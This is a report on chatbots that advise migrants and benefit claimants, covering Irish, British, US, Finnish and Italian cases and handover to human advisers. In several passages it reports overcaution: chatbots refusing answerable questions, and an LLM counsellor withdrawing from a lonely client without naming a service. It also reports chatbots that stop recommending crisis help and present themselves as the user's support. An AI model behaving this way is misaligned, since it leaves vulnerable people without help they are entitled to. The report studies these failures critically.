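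Sometimes the alternative to machine translation is no interpreter at all. Bianet's *Iraqi refugee denied Kurdish interpreter during asylum interview in Afyonkarahisar* reports on Saleh Omar Jalal, who says that Turkish officials interviewed him without the Kurdish interpreter he had asked for and registered him as an Afghan. No AI was involved, and a translation app might have helped him spot the wrong nationality. A service that cannot get an interpreter the same day can still use the software to explain which papers to bring and to arrange the appointment, and wait for the interpreter before discussing the claim.

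## Wrong, outdated and incomplete answers

A client can get wrong advice even when speech recognition and translation work perfectly. Suppose an asylum seeker in Ireland types, in good English, "My claim was refused. Where do I send my appeal?" Ireland has had two appeals bodies since 12 June 2026. According to the International Protection Appeals Tribunal's *Contact Details*, people who applied for asylum on or after that date appeal to a new tribunal, while the old one keeps the cases that the asylum office decided before then. The client hasn't said when they applied or when their claim was decided, so a chatbot that answers without asking has to guess which tribunal is right. If it guesses wrong, the client may lose part of a short appeal period finding out.

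### Why chatbots get rules wrong

The client in this example has left out a decisive fact, as clients often do because they don't know which facts the rules depend on. An adviser would ask when she applied. A language model can do the same, but unless its instructions or training lead it to, it works from the text it has and tends to answer for the most common case.

The software may also fail to find the right document. A search for passages about asylum appeals will return pages on both tribunals, since the pages use nearly the same wording. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when the search succeeds, the model may not apply the conditions in the order the law requires.

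A 21-page Danish guideline on grants for students with disabilities explains on page 14 what happens when the agency asks an applicant for more information. If the applicant neither replies nor asks for more time, the agency decides based on the information it has, which often means a rejection. A student who asks a chatbot "What documents do I need?" will probably get the passages about documents but not this rule.

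A correct answer can also become wrong when the rules change. Since 12 June 2026, people who receive protection in Ireland have had to wait two years before applying for their families to join them, according to the government press release *Minister Jim O'Callaghan welcomes commencement of the International Protection Act 2026* (EIN Presswire, 2026). Language models learn from years of older text, so their training data may contain the old rule far more often than the new one.

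Some procedures are not public. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of AI models' answers about SNAP, the United States food assistance programme, includes a conversation with a client in Missouri who is no longer eligible and wants to know how long she can still spend the money on her benefit card. Federal rules let each state either remove the money after 274 days without a purchase or return, or remove each deposit after 274 days whether or not she uses the card. Missouri uses the second method. The model found both methods but could not find out which one Missouri uses, because the state's website doesn't give it and the internal policy memos are behind a password. Its answer acknowledged this and advised the client to plan for the stricter method. The advice was safe, but the conversation met only three of the five points on the experts' list.

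AI4Europe's *A Transparent and Explainable Dialogue System for Immigration Services*, on the prototype asylum chatbot ACME, reports that experienced asylum practitioners rely on unwritten practice. Authorities also restrict access to asylum applications and court decisions to keep applicants safe, so models trained on public text have little information about how officials decide cases.

Finally, several rules may interact. A family's food assistance depends on who belongs to the household, whose income counts, which expenses the office deducts and what limit the state applies. A mistake about whether a grandmother belongs changes both the income counted and the limit. If a model handled each of three steps correctly nine times out of ten, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all three right only 73 per cent of the time.

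### True answers that leave something out

An incomplete answer can do as much harm as a false one, and it is harder to catch. If everything in it is true, a client who checks it will find no errors. The vaccine list in Thai, for example, named only one vaccine out of eleven.

Omissions are especially harmful under Ireland's new asylum procedure. Cathal Malone, an immigration lawyer quoted in The Irish Times' *New rules for asylum applications see big decrease in successful claims* (2026), says applicants used to take the first questionnaire away and complete it over several weeks. They now fill it in on a device at the asylum office, in English, often through an interpreter. An omission or a wrong date can damage an applicant's credibility for the rest of the case. The new tribunal decides most appeals without an oral hearing, and Malone says applicants cannot introduce new evidence.

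Suppose a client asks what to bring to her first appointment, and a chatbot correctly lists her passport, photographs and letters but doesn't mention that she will have to complete a questionnaire there. She may arrive without having worked out the dates she needs for it. An adviser would have told her about the questionnaire even though she asked only what to bring.

### Erin, the Irish asylum chatbot

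Ireland's International Protection Office, the part of the Department of Justice that handles asylum applications, closed its customer phone line on 12 August 2024. Its *Phone Line Update* listed email addresses for a few topics, such as accommodation and work permits, and suggested that people with an urgent query try a chatbot named Erin. The office's automatic email reply did the same. The Irish Times (2025) reported that the department hoped its public chatbots would reduce the number of queries and free staff for complex issues.

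In spring 2025, Dublin Inquirer's *For “urgent” questions, the Department of Justice directs asylum seekers* compared Erin's answers with the advice of Wendy Lyon, an immigration solicitor. One question was whether a person still waiting for a decision could travel back to their country of birth, for example after a death in the family. Erin's answer was to apply for a travel document by emailing the Ministerial Decision Unit. Lyon explained that this unit deals only with permission to leave, which it often refuses. A different office issues travel documents, and its form has no option for people still in the asylum process. A client who followed Erin's answer would have written to the wrong office for a document they probably could not get.

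The other question was whether a lawyer could come to the asylum interview. Erin answered that the applicant could email to ask. Lyon corrected this, saying that applicants can email to notify the office, but the office cannot keep the lawyer out. Erin's answer made a right sound like something the office could refuse. Asylum seekers told the newspaper that emails to the office could go unanswered for a long time, and someone who asked for permission and heard nothing might well go to the interview alone. Erin also called the interview the "section 35 interview", after a clause in the law, a term that is hard to understand even for people with good English.

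Visitors had to click "Yes, I accept" before they could ask Erin anything, but they could accept the disclaimer, which was in English, without opening it. The International Protection Office's *chatbot erin disclaimer* stated that Erin did not give legal advice, that people used it at their own risk, and that the department accepted no responsibility for "any errors, omissions or misleading statements". Such a warning gives clients no way to find out what an answer has left out. The disclaimer also recommended contacting an adviser or solicitor for specific advice, which was little help to people who were using Erin because they couldn't reach anyone.

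The newspaper also spoke to Tebogo Brian Mogotsi, an asylum seeker who had not used Erin. He was sleeping rough when the office gave him a bundle of documents, and he was too exhausted to read them. As a result, he didn't learn that he could apply for a state-funded lawyer, went to his interview without legal advice, and was refused. An accurate chatbot would have helped him only if it had mentioned the lawyer unprompted, because he didn't know to ask about one.

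The department had not answered the newspaper's questions of 13 March 2025 when the article appeared. Dublin Inquirer's *Was the Department of Justice using experimental chatbots to give immigration advice?* reported its reply later that year. A spokesperson said that Erin and the department's other chatbot, Tara, were there to make the information on its websites more accessible and did not offer "detailed personal or legal advice". But whether a person can fly home to see her dying mother is a personal and legal question, and the office had been sending urgent questions to Erin.

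On 4 November 2025 the justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, told parliament that the department had retired Erin and that it had used scripted answers and no AI. The wrong office and the missing right were therefore errors in the script. A language model that draws on the same text would repeat those errors and could add invented content, as language models are known to do.

### Tara and the present service

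Tara, which answers questions about citizenship and immigration other than asylum, also began with scripted answers. In 2023 the department told parliament that it used no chatbots based on language models (Oireachtas, 2023), but Tara now runs on Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. In a trial run, officials marked almost all of the new version's answers as correct. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained the answers and asked Lyon to review them, and she found errors that the officials had missed, Dublin Inquirer reported.

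According to one answer, any adult who had legally lived in Ireland for five years could apply for citizenship. Years on a student permit don't count, so a person can live there legally for almost a decade without qualifying. According to another, a long-term resident who had recently become an EU citizen should apply for residence rights as the *family member* of an EU citizen, when the person probably no longer needed to apply for anything. A reader who compares the answers with a general web page, without a particular client in mind, can easily miss both mistakes. The department did not say whether a lawyer had checked the answers.

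The AI chatbot was still in use in September 2026. In the Irish Examiner's *Department of Justice criticised for using AI to manage immigration status* (2026), the department says the chatbot relies only on the immigration service's website and doesn't use personal data to make decisions, and O'Callaghan says staff can take over complex issues at any stage. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties says it learned through Freedom of Information requests that the department had carried out no tender or risk assessment, but O'Callaghan says appropriate risk assessment and oversight are in place.

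The asylum office's new website has no visible chatbot. As of July 2026, the site was available in 22 languages, with separate sections for people who applied before and after 12 June (International Protection Office, 2026). The International Protection Office's *Contact* page gives email and street addresses but no phone number, so the office has dropped the chatbot without bringing back the phone line. The old notice about the phone line was still directing urgent queries to the chatbot, Erin, in January 2026, at least two months after the office retired it.

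Chatbots may be used for asylum advice again. The EU's new asylum rules require "legal counselling" early in the procedure. Dublin Inquirer's *Chatbots considered for providing legal counselling to people seeking asylum, documents suggest* reports that a department official had offered to include chatbots in a funding application for this counselling. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission considers chatbots unsuitable for it.

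### A test with food assistance questions

The Irish reports rely on a handful of answers and one solicitor's judgement, so they can't show how often chatbots get rules wrong. Public Benefits Bench gives a better idea, although it covers only SNAP, an American federal programme. The states run SNAP, some through their counties, and income limits, work requirements and renewal dates vary from place to place.

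The test has 459 scenarios from all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. Each has an opening question, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, and facts that come out only in conversation, such as the size of the bonus. For each scenario, SNAP experts approved a list of about seven criteria that a reliable answer should meet. One language model plays the client, and another checks the answers against the list. The published scores are the share of criteria met in a random sample of 230 scenarios.

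In June 2026 Vals AI published results for 12 models under four conditions. The averages were:

| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation with follow-up questions | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Conversation raised the average by about 25 percentage points, and web search by about 5. Two of the models did slightly worse on single answers when they could search. More searching didn't reliably help. Kimi K2.6 ran about 58 searches per question in the last condition and scored 56.6 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.8 ran about 19 and had the highest score, 68.1 per cent.

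Vals AI explains the gain from conversation by comparing it to a good interview with a caseworker, in which the right questions bring out the right facts. That is plausible, but the Missouri conversation suggests that the simulated client also contributes, because the client sends five detailed follow-up questions about dates, notices and what counts as using the card. The simulated clients also followed their instructions almost perfectly. A worried person writing short messages in a second language would give the chatbot much less information, so the conversation scores are probably higher than they would be with such a client.

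The grading, by contrast, may make the scores too low. The grading model's verdicts matched those of SNAP experts about 81 per cent of the time. In 15 cases the model failed an answer that the expert had passed, and in 7 it passed an answer that the expert had failed.

By 12 October 2026, newer models had raised the best score to 76.93 per cent, which Claude Opus 5 achieved. It took an average of 30 minutes per question, longer than most people would wait in a chat window. Gemini 3.8 Flash took just over three minutes and scored 65.29 per cent.

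On a list of seven points, a score of 77 per cent means that the average answer meets between five and six. It doesn't measure how many clients would get a correct answer, because the missing points could be concentrated in a few very bad answers, leaving most clients with everything they need, or spread so evenly that almost every client misses something. The score also gives a missing detail about a phone line the same weight as a mistake about eligibility.

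On citizenship and immigration status, the 12 models averaged 51.7 per cent, one of the lowest results for any topic. This average is unreliable because it comes from only six questions, and Vals AI acknowledges that the test needs more questions about immigration. A law of July 2025 changed which non-citizens can get SNAP, and the models generally scored lower on questions about recent changes. They scored higher on exceptions to the work requirements, although the same law had changed those too. Vals AI suspects that the newest models had learned about the work requirements because people discussed them widely online. If so, models may remain weakest on changes that affect small groups, as many immigration rules do.

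### GOV.UK Chat and its 90 per cent

The British government reports a much higher figure for its own chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about public services, from tax to visas, using only the guidance on the government's website. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it roughly 26,000 questions. Its accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest measurement to 90 per cent in the latest, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The service credits its data scientists and better underlying models.

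It would be wrong to conclude that GOV.UK Chat beats the best model on the American test by 13 points. The two figures measure different things:

| | Public Benefits Bench | GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One American programme with rules that vary by state | British government services in general |
| What the percentage counts | Points that the answers meet | Answers rated accurate |
| Standard | SNAP policy and practice, including some unpublished rules | Guidance published on GOV.UK |
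| Unanswered questions | Lower the score | Have a separate figure, the answer rate |
| Who measured | An outside tester | The developer |

The British measure is stricter about partial answers. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published content, so an answer that covers six points out of seven could fail, while the American test would give it 86 per cent. But the British measure is more lenient about local procedures, because an answer that omits one can count as accurate if the guidance doesn't mention it either. In the Missouri example, by contrast, a model lost points for a rule it had no way of looking up.

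GOV.UK Chat answers 88 per cent of the questions within its scope and leaves the rest unanswered. If the 90 per cent accuracy figure refers only to those answers, about 79 per cent of questions within its scope get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). The Government Digital Service adds that inaccurate answers often cover only part of a question, so incompleteness accounts for much of the remaining problem there too.

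### Official sources and refusals

The usual remedy is to restrict the chatbot to official sources. Ireland's AskCI, for example, uses only verified content from the public information site citizensinformation.ie, according to the Citizens Information Board's *AskCI shortlisted for European Social Services Awards 2026*. This keeps out forum posts and other countries' rules, and it gives the client a page to check the answer against.

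Such a restriction takes more work than choosing a website. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the software filters out less authoritative and outdated pages, then splits the remaining pages into sections with their headings attached. After a search by meaning, it re-ranks the results to put more current types of document first. Keeping the headings matters because a section can mislead without its context. The International Protection Office's *PRE* (2026), a help page for asylum applicants, opens with a notice that the page applies only to applications made before 12 June 2026. If the software separates a later paragraph from that notice, the old rule looks like the current rule for everyone.

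Official pages can also be wrong. In November 2025, the International Protection Office's notice about asylum questionnaires, *APPLICATIONS FOR INTERNATIONAL PROTECTION* (2022), still gave the number and opening hours of the closed phone line. A chatbot that draws on this notice could tell a client to call the closed line and link to a government page as proof. An organisation that sets up such a chatbot therefore needs someone to delete old pages on the day a rule changes, and preferably someone to publish the procedures that only staff know. Vals AI recommends that American agencies publish such procedures, or at least give chatbots access to internal manuals.

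A chatbot can also decline to answer. When the guidance doesn't fully cover a question, GOV.UK Chat gives a partial answer that acknowledges the gap, or none at all. This works well when the documents don't contain the answer, but less well when the chatbot finds a passage that looks right but applies to someone else, because nothing then signals that the answer is uncertain. Such a rule would probably not prevent mistakes like Tara's answer about five years of residence.

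Chatbots can also refuse too often. In the first GOV.UK Chat pilot, some people asked questions that the guidance covered but got no answer because of how they had phrased them. A refusal also helps only if the client has somewhere else to go. The Missouri conversation is a good model. The answer identified the one point that still needed confirming, and gave the number of the office that could confirm it and the exact question to ask. GOV.UK Chat cannot yet pass people on to an adviser, although its developers are working on it.

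### Compulsory questions and written rules

Follow-up questions are the most promising remedy for missing facts, given the large gain from conversation on the American test. Their value depends on what prompts the chatbot to ask them. GOV.UK Chat asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous, a feature its developers added after people had received no answer. But a clear question can still lack the fact that decides the case. "Can I apply for citizenship after five years in Ireland?" is not ambiguous, so a language model may not ask what permit the client held. A service can avoid this by making certain questions compulsory. For example, the chatbot could ask every asylum applicant for the date of application before it searches for anything.

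In *A Chatbot for Asylum-Seeking Migrants in Europe*, Fazzinga, Palmieri and colleagues (2024) describe ACME, their chatbot for finding the highest level of protection that a person can apply for. One part of the software recognises facts in what the client writes. Another applies rules drawn up by experts, using a method called computational argumentation. The rules form a network in which some facts support a conclusion and others defeat it. ACME selects its own questions and keeps asking until no missing fact could defeat its answer.

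The citizenship question shows how this would work, although it isn't one of ACME's own cases. "I have lived legally in Ireland for five years" supports the conclusion "you can apply", unless it is also true that "some of those years were on a student permit". If the client hasn't mentioned permits, the second statement could still be true, so the software has to ask about it before it can answer. If she says she spent two years as a student, the conclusion no longer holds, and the software can tell her which fact ruled it out.

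Experts supply ACME's rules, so it doesn't have to reconstruct them from public text. AI4Europe describes ACME as a prototype that guides asylum seekers without replacing legal experts.

The Danish prototype that Chalkidis and colleagues describe follows a similar principle but also accounts for time. Its rule engine tracks what has happened in a case, what must happen next and by when. If the agency asks a student for medical information and sets a deadline, the engine records that she has to reply. If the deadline passes and she has neither replied nor asked for more time, the engine no longer lets her do either. The engine chooses each question, and the language model only converts the client's reply into a value that the engine can use. In the demonstration, which uses old Covid-19 guidance, the software asks whether the client lives with the infected person. When the client replies,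 "No way, it is my neighbor", the software records "No" and displays it under the reply, where the client can correct it.

This design prevents the language model from inventing a rule or skipping a step, but the model can still misread a reply. If it wrongly records "Yes", the engine will apply its rules to that mistake, because it checks only that a reply has the right form, such as a date where it needs a date. The researchers have not yet evaluated the prototype with realistic cases. They report that these rule models become hard to understand and manage beyond 20 to 30 activities, which rules out encoding all of immigration law in a single model.

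Erin shows that a predictable system can still be consistently wrong. Experts have to write the rules, and somebody has to revise them whenever the law changes. That effort is easiest to justify for a few questions where a mistake deprives the client of a right, such as those about appeal routes and deadlines. Retrieval from official pages can handle questions about opening hours and lists of documents.

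Writing a rule precisely also exposes gaps in the official text. The Irish notice about appeals assigns cases to the new tribunal by the date of application and to the old one by the date of the decision. Taken literally, it doesn't cover a person who applied in May 2026 and was refused in July. A language model would probably choose one tribunal and give its address. Someone encoding the rule would notice the missing case and could raise it with the tribunals before a client asked about it.

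## Recognising when a person must take over

A domestic worker in Hong Kong might ask a chatbot, "Can my employer keep my passport?" The chatbot could explain the law in a sentence or two, but an employer who keeps a worker's passport may also be withholding her wages or locking her in at night. A caseworker would ask whether she is safe before explaining the law, so the software should pass the conversation to a human adviser, a step called handover. For this to work, the software has to detect the warning sign and the client has to agree. An adviser with the right knowledge then has to be available and learn what she has already said.

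### Signals that call for a person

Some signs that a person must take over point to danger, such as violence, trafficking or thoughts of suicide. Others are legal, such as a running appeal period, when a mistake can make the client lose a right, or a question about the client's own application, when the answer is in a file that the chatbot usually can't open. A client who asks for a person should get one without having to give a reason. The messages in this table are invented.

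| Signal | What a client might write | What the software can look for | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | "How do I stop my husband getting angry?" | The meaning of the message, not only words like "abuse" | A caseworker trained in domestic violence |
| Trafficking or forced labour | "Can my employer keep my passport?" | Facts that occur together, such as a withheld passport, unpaid wages and a debt to a recruiter | A caseworker who can arrange shelter and legal help |
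| Severe distress | "I can't do this any more" | The meaning, followed by a direct question about safety | A crisis service or trained counsellor |
| Deadline | "They refused me last week" | The date of the decision | A legal adviser, the same day if necessary |
| Own case | "Why is my application taking so long?" | "My application" or a reference number | Somebody with access to the file |

A handover to the wrong person doesn't solve the problem. A charity's adviser can't see the immigration agency's files, and the agency's permit staff may not know how to help a woman whose husband hits her.

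Deadlines need the least interpretation. If the chatbot asks every client with a refusal letter when it arrived, it can work out how much time is left. It shouldn't wait for the client to sound upset, because someone who doesn't know how short the period is may mention the letter calmly.

### How software detects a signal

The simplest detector is a list of words, such as "hit" or "suicide", that trigger a handover. Advisers can read and correct the list, but the list misses anything a client phrases differently. A more flexible method is a classifier, which developers train on messages that people have labelled as serious or not. It gives each new message a score between 0 and 1, and every message above a threshold chosen by the organisation goes to a person. A third method is to have a language model assign each message to a category by following a written guideline.

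In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort messages into green, yellow and red by how stressed the writer seemed. Four psychologists from university support teams tried an early version while an actor played a stressed first-year student. They were very satisfied with the sorting, especially of the green messages. But they often rewrote the software's suggested replies to red messages because they found those replies vague or robotic. In this small test, the software was better at recognising serious distress than at responding to it.

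Real clients are harder to interpret than an actor told to seem stressed. Hussain and Spencer's *Chatbots and the Complexities of Delivering AI-enabled Support to Survivors* describes what the non-profit Chayn learned from Little Window, its chatbot for survivors of abuse. Most people asked things like "How can I make my mother-in-law approve of me?" rather than writing that they were facing domestic abuse. Speakers of Arabic, Hindi, Urdu and Bangla often switched to English to describe sexual assault. Hussain and Spencer attribute this to cultures where people don't talk about it, so survivors never learn the words in their own language. A detector that works only in the language the client selected could miss these disclosures.

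### Misses, false alarms and staff time

Suppose a service has 1,000 conversations in a month, and 20 of them contain a serious disclosure. Its detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980.

- Disclosures found: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- Disclosures missed: 20 − 18 = 2
- False alarms: 0.05 × 980 = 49
- Share of handovers that are real: 18 / (18 + 49) = 27 per cent

The detector classifies 95 per cent of conversations correctly, but nearly three out of four handovers are false alarms. A detector that never flagged anything would classify 98 per cent correctly and miss everyone who needed a person to take over, so a supplier's overall accuracy figure is useless here.

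The share of real handovers is low because disclosures are rare. If 100 of the 1,000 conversations contained a disclosure, the same detector would find 90 and raise 45 false alarms, so two thirds of the handovers would be real. Software that works well in a women's shelter may therefore send mostly false alarms to the staff of a city's general information service.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The next table compares three settings, using invented but plausible error rates and an assumed 15 minutes of an adviser's time per handover.

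| Setting | Found | Missed | False alarms | Real handovers | Adviser time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 1% | 14 | 6 | 10 | 58% | 6 hours |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% | 17 hours |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 15% | 19 | 1 | 147 | 11% | 42 hours |

Moving from the second setting to the third finds one more person and takes about 25 more hours. This is probably worth it if that person's life is in danger. But with a single adviser on duty, the real disclosure may have to wait behind a dozen false alarms. A service can use different thresholds for different signals, and a direct question such as "Are you safe where you are now?" can settle some doubtful cases before they reach an adviser.

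Because advisers see all 49 false alarms but nobody sees the two misses, staff will tend to ask for a stricter threshold, and they won't see the additional misses it causes in their daily work. A random sample of 100 of the 933 unflagged conversations has about an 80 per cent chance of containing neither miss, so it makes more sense to read the conversations that scored just below the threshold. When a client turns up in a crisis, staff can also ask whether she had used the chatbot before.

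### General chatbots in counselling conversations

The best-known list of what can go wrong comes from *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, by Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) at Brown University. They followed seven trained peer counsellors for 18 months. The counsellors wrote instructions to make general language models follow cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured form of talking therapy, and tested them on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists then evaluated 27 simulated sessions based on transcripts of real ones.

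The researchers identified 15 ethical risks in five groups: poor adaptation to the client's situation, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, unfair discrimination, and poor handling of safety and crises. The last group matters most for handover. Sometimes the chatbot carried on when it should have referred the client to someone qualified, and sometimes it detected a sensitive topic and withdrew. In one simulated session, a client wrote that they felt lonely and depressed. The chatbot replied that it could not help and recommended talking to a mental health professional or a trusted person, but did not name a service. The client had already mentioned rejection, and a psychologist judged that the chatbot had rejected them again. Another psychologist said that, in the best case, the client would have gone directly to a person with more training.

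One peer counsellor also noticed that the platform often flagged messages as violations of its terms when the abuser was a woman, but let the session continue when the abuser was a man. A domestic worker abused by her female employer might be cut off this way. This is one person's observation, and the study gives no failure rates. The models, which ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, are all long outdated. The study is most useful as a list of things to test in a current system.

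Newer tests do give failure rates, and they suggest that the first reply is a poor guide to the rest of the conversation. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) reports results for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in mental health conversations set in China. In 120 scenarios about competence, scope and referral, the models broke an ethical rule in their first reply 15 per cent of the time. When the first reply was acceptable, a later one broke a rule 55 per cent of the time. Overall, the models broke a rule in about 62 per cent of conversations (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.55), so a test that stopped after one reply would have found only about a quarter of the conversations that failed.

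For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Each conversation opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, at one of three levels of severity. Whenever the chatbot recommended a person or service outside the conversation, the scripted user declined, up to ten times. The scripted user then changed the subject to medieval history.

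The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7 per cent of the conversations. The chatbots differed widely in how long they continued to recommend it after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, almost always stopping at the first. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. The researchers could compare two versions of five chatbots, and in each case the newer version stopped sooner.

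About half of the conversations included a new recommendation after the change of subject. The odds of a new recommendation were ten times higher when the user had disclosed an intention to act than when the user had disclosed only a wish to be dead.

A chatbot can keep repeating a recommendation without giving better support. The chatbots urged the user to get help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping the user in only 2 per cent of them. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7 per cent of its replies after the change of subject. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal but rarely mentioned outside help. Chatbots that stopped recommending help early were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

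Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be. Their scripted user had no background, wrote in English and never explained a refusal. The researchers also tested the models without the instructions that a consumer app or counselling service might add, so a service's own chatbot may behave differently. The service can run the same test on its chatbot, and should repeat it when the supplier changes the model.

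### Chatbots built for mental health and abuse

There is less evidence on purpose-built services, though they might be expected to do better. *Enabling access or automating empathy* (Spencer and Masboungi, 2025) examines whether chatbots can support survivors of gender-based violence in wars and humanitarian emergencies. The review draws on research, expert interviews and an examination of five chatbots built for mental health support. The developers of all five state that their chatbot is not for people in crisis.

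Spencer and Masboungi report that when one of them posed as a survivor and told a chatbot about violence, it repeatedly replied that its servers seemed to be down and asked her to try later. Another chatbot, Elomia, recognised direct questions about violence and displayed a window that said the app was "not sufficient" for abuse or trauma and offered a crisis hotline. Spencer and Masboungi consider this a strong safeguard but warn that it could put survivors off, because some people stop looking for help after being sent from one service to another.

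There is also a case for using software alongside existing services. The review cites a report that Limbic's tools, including a chatbot, increased referrals to specialised mental health care in the United Kingdom by 15 per cent, and by 31 per cent among ethnic minorities. This is some evidence that a chatbot can bring people to human help, but it comes from a country with a functioning health service. Spencer and Masboungi conclude that in emergencies the risks still outweigh the benefits, and that organisations should use such chatbots only where human services exist. They did not interview survivors, and they held too few trial conversations to tell how often the failures occur. Elrha's *Evidence from the frontline*, a podcast series for humanitarian workers, likewise describes the evidence on AI chatbots as very limited and calls for crisis protocols before organisations use them more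 widely.

Chayn's experience is the most instructive because it involved real users. Little Window was a mostly menu-based search assistant for information about domestic abuse, divorce and asylum. Its opening message made clear that no human staffed it, but the chat logs showed that people used it as a crisis service anyway and ignored the message or didn't notice it. The error rate was very high, and Chayn took the chatbot down in 2020, after three years. Chayn now offers one-to-one chat with trained people.

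A migrant service can't rely on a disclaimer to stop clients from disclosing serious problems, so even a chatbot that covers only housing or language courses needs a way to bring in a person when a client writes about violence.

### PoBot, Kamu and Sportellino

The Day After AI reports that PoBot, the chatbot for domestic workers in Hong Kong, leaves cases involving violence or emotional distress to caseworkers at Migrasia, the organisation that runs it. Automating routine answers is meant to give staff more time for complex cases such as trafficking. According to Migrasia's *PoBot* page, the chatbot draws on 216 documents and 70,000 anonymised conversations between specialists and migrant workers. Those conversations could help it detect cases that need a caseworker, since they contain the words workers used.

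But Migrasia also advertises PoBot for mental health support at hours when human support may not be available. If a worker writes at midnight that her employer has hit her, the referral rule applies, but there may be no one available to take over. The published count of interactions doesn't show how many reached a caseworker, or how many should have.

The Finnish Immigration Service's chatbot, Kamu, at first could pass clients to staff but later could not. According to the agency's *Extended service hours for telephone service and chat from 5 November* (2018), Kamu answered common questions around the clock and, on weekdays from 9 to 16, passed clients to a live chat with staff when necessary. According to the agency's later *Chatbot* page, Kamu gave only general advice, could not answer questions about a client's own situation, and was not to receive personal information. Experts at the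 agency wrote its answers, but clients could not reach those experts through the chatbot.

Yet clients most often asked Kamu about the processing time and stage of applications, usually their own. Kamu could give only the general estimate also on the agency's website. For a while it could look up an application's place in the queue, but in June 2024 the Finnish Immigration Service (2024) announced that it suspected misuse of this function, which was by then out of service. The agency shut Kamu down on 31 October 2024 because the chatbot could not meet customers' needs (Finnish Immigration Service, *Kamu the chatbot will no longer be available for use*, 2024).

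The general-advice rule kept Kamu from giving wrong answers about individual cases, but it also left clients without an answer to the question they came with. A government bill would let Finnish authorities use generative AI for advice from 2027 while keeping the right to human advice, according to Dawn.fi's *Lakimuutos tulossa* (2026). Clients will ask a new chatbot the same personal questions, so the live chat that Kamu had in 2018 would be worth bringing back.

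Sportellino, a non-profit chatbot in Italy, answers migrants' questions on WhatsApp and Telegram and leaves complex cases to help-desk staff. In Global Voices' *‘Sportellino’ is an AI chatbot who helps migrants navigate the maze* (2026), its head of operations describes a Nigerian man who used it to understand that he was being exploited at work and what protection he could get. He then emailed the operators, who guided him to a local protection network. But the handover depended on him contacting the operators, and a more frightened client, or one who couldn't write an email, might have stopped at the chatbot's answer.

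### A scheme with three levels

In most of these services, either the chatbot answers or a person does. Wen and colleagues propose adding a middle option. With the client's consent, the software would reply on its own when messages show little stress, a moderator would review its replies when stress is moderate, and a professional would step in directly when stress is high. One practitioner could then supervise several conversations at once.

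In migrant counselling, the software might explain on its own how to register an address. If a client writes that she hasn't slept since her application was refused, a moderator would read the draft reply before she receives it. If she writes that her husband has threatened her, a caseworker would take over. The moderator's review also limits the harm from sorting mistakes, because a person still sees a serious message that the software wrongly sorts as moderate. Moderators don't have to approve routine drafts.

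Wen and colleagues have not tested the scheme. Ten people with a background in psychology tried their prototype by playing distressed students for a few minutes at a time. Unlike the scheme, the prototype responded to red messages by ending the dialogue and listing helplines and counselling services, so the client would have had to make the call herself. In the trial with the four psychologists, a person reviewed every message. Under the scheme, nobody would read the green ones, so a serious message among them would get an automatic reply.

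Sorting by stress is also too narrow for migrant counselling. A client who calmly mentions a refusal from two weeks ago would count as green, although she may have only days left to appeal. A service that adopts the scheme should sort by what the client could lose as well as by how she feels, and refer every case with a running deadline to a person.

### When nobody is available

Recognising that a client needs a person achieves little if no adviser is available. The Finnish Immigration Service's phone line is normally open for 28 hours a week, according to its *Telephone service* page, and was open for only 15 hours a week between 22 June and 31 July 2026. A client whom a chatbot sent there at a random hour in a normal week would find it open about one time in six, and would need to speak Finnish, Swedish or English. In January 2026 the agency announced that it had lost about a quarter of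 its service-point staff and would move staff there from its other customer service channels. It expects its level of service to be permanently lower. Ireland's asylum office went further by closing its phone line and suggesting that people with urgent queries use a chatbot instead of speaking to staff.

A chatbot should check the advisers' hours before it offers a handover. If no adviser is available, it can give the time when one will be, ask for a safe way to reach the client, and put the client at the front of the next morning's queue if a deadline is close. For immediate danger, it should show an emergency number that works at night. That message should be fixed text stored separately from the language model, so that it still appears when the model's servers are down.

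### When the client has to start again

Even when an adviser answers, the client may have to repeat everything, because an email or a hotline call doesn't include the earlier conversation. Describing violence a second time is painful, and a client may leave out a date that she thinks she has already given.

A good handover includes the message that triggered it, both in the client's own words and in translation, because the translation may contain errors. The adviser also needs to know the client's language, the dates and facts collected so far, and what the chatbot has already advised, so that she can correct any mistakes. She can then confirm the main points instead of asking the client to explain everything again.

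This record can also put the client at risk. Spencer and Masboungi point out that families may share a phone and that male relatives or the abuser may monitor it. Hussain and Spencer recommend that a chatbot for survivors save nothing on the user's side. The record should therefore go to the adviser but not stay in the client's chat window, and the adviser shouldn't call back before knowing when it is safe to call.

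### When the client refuses

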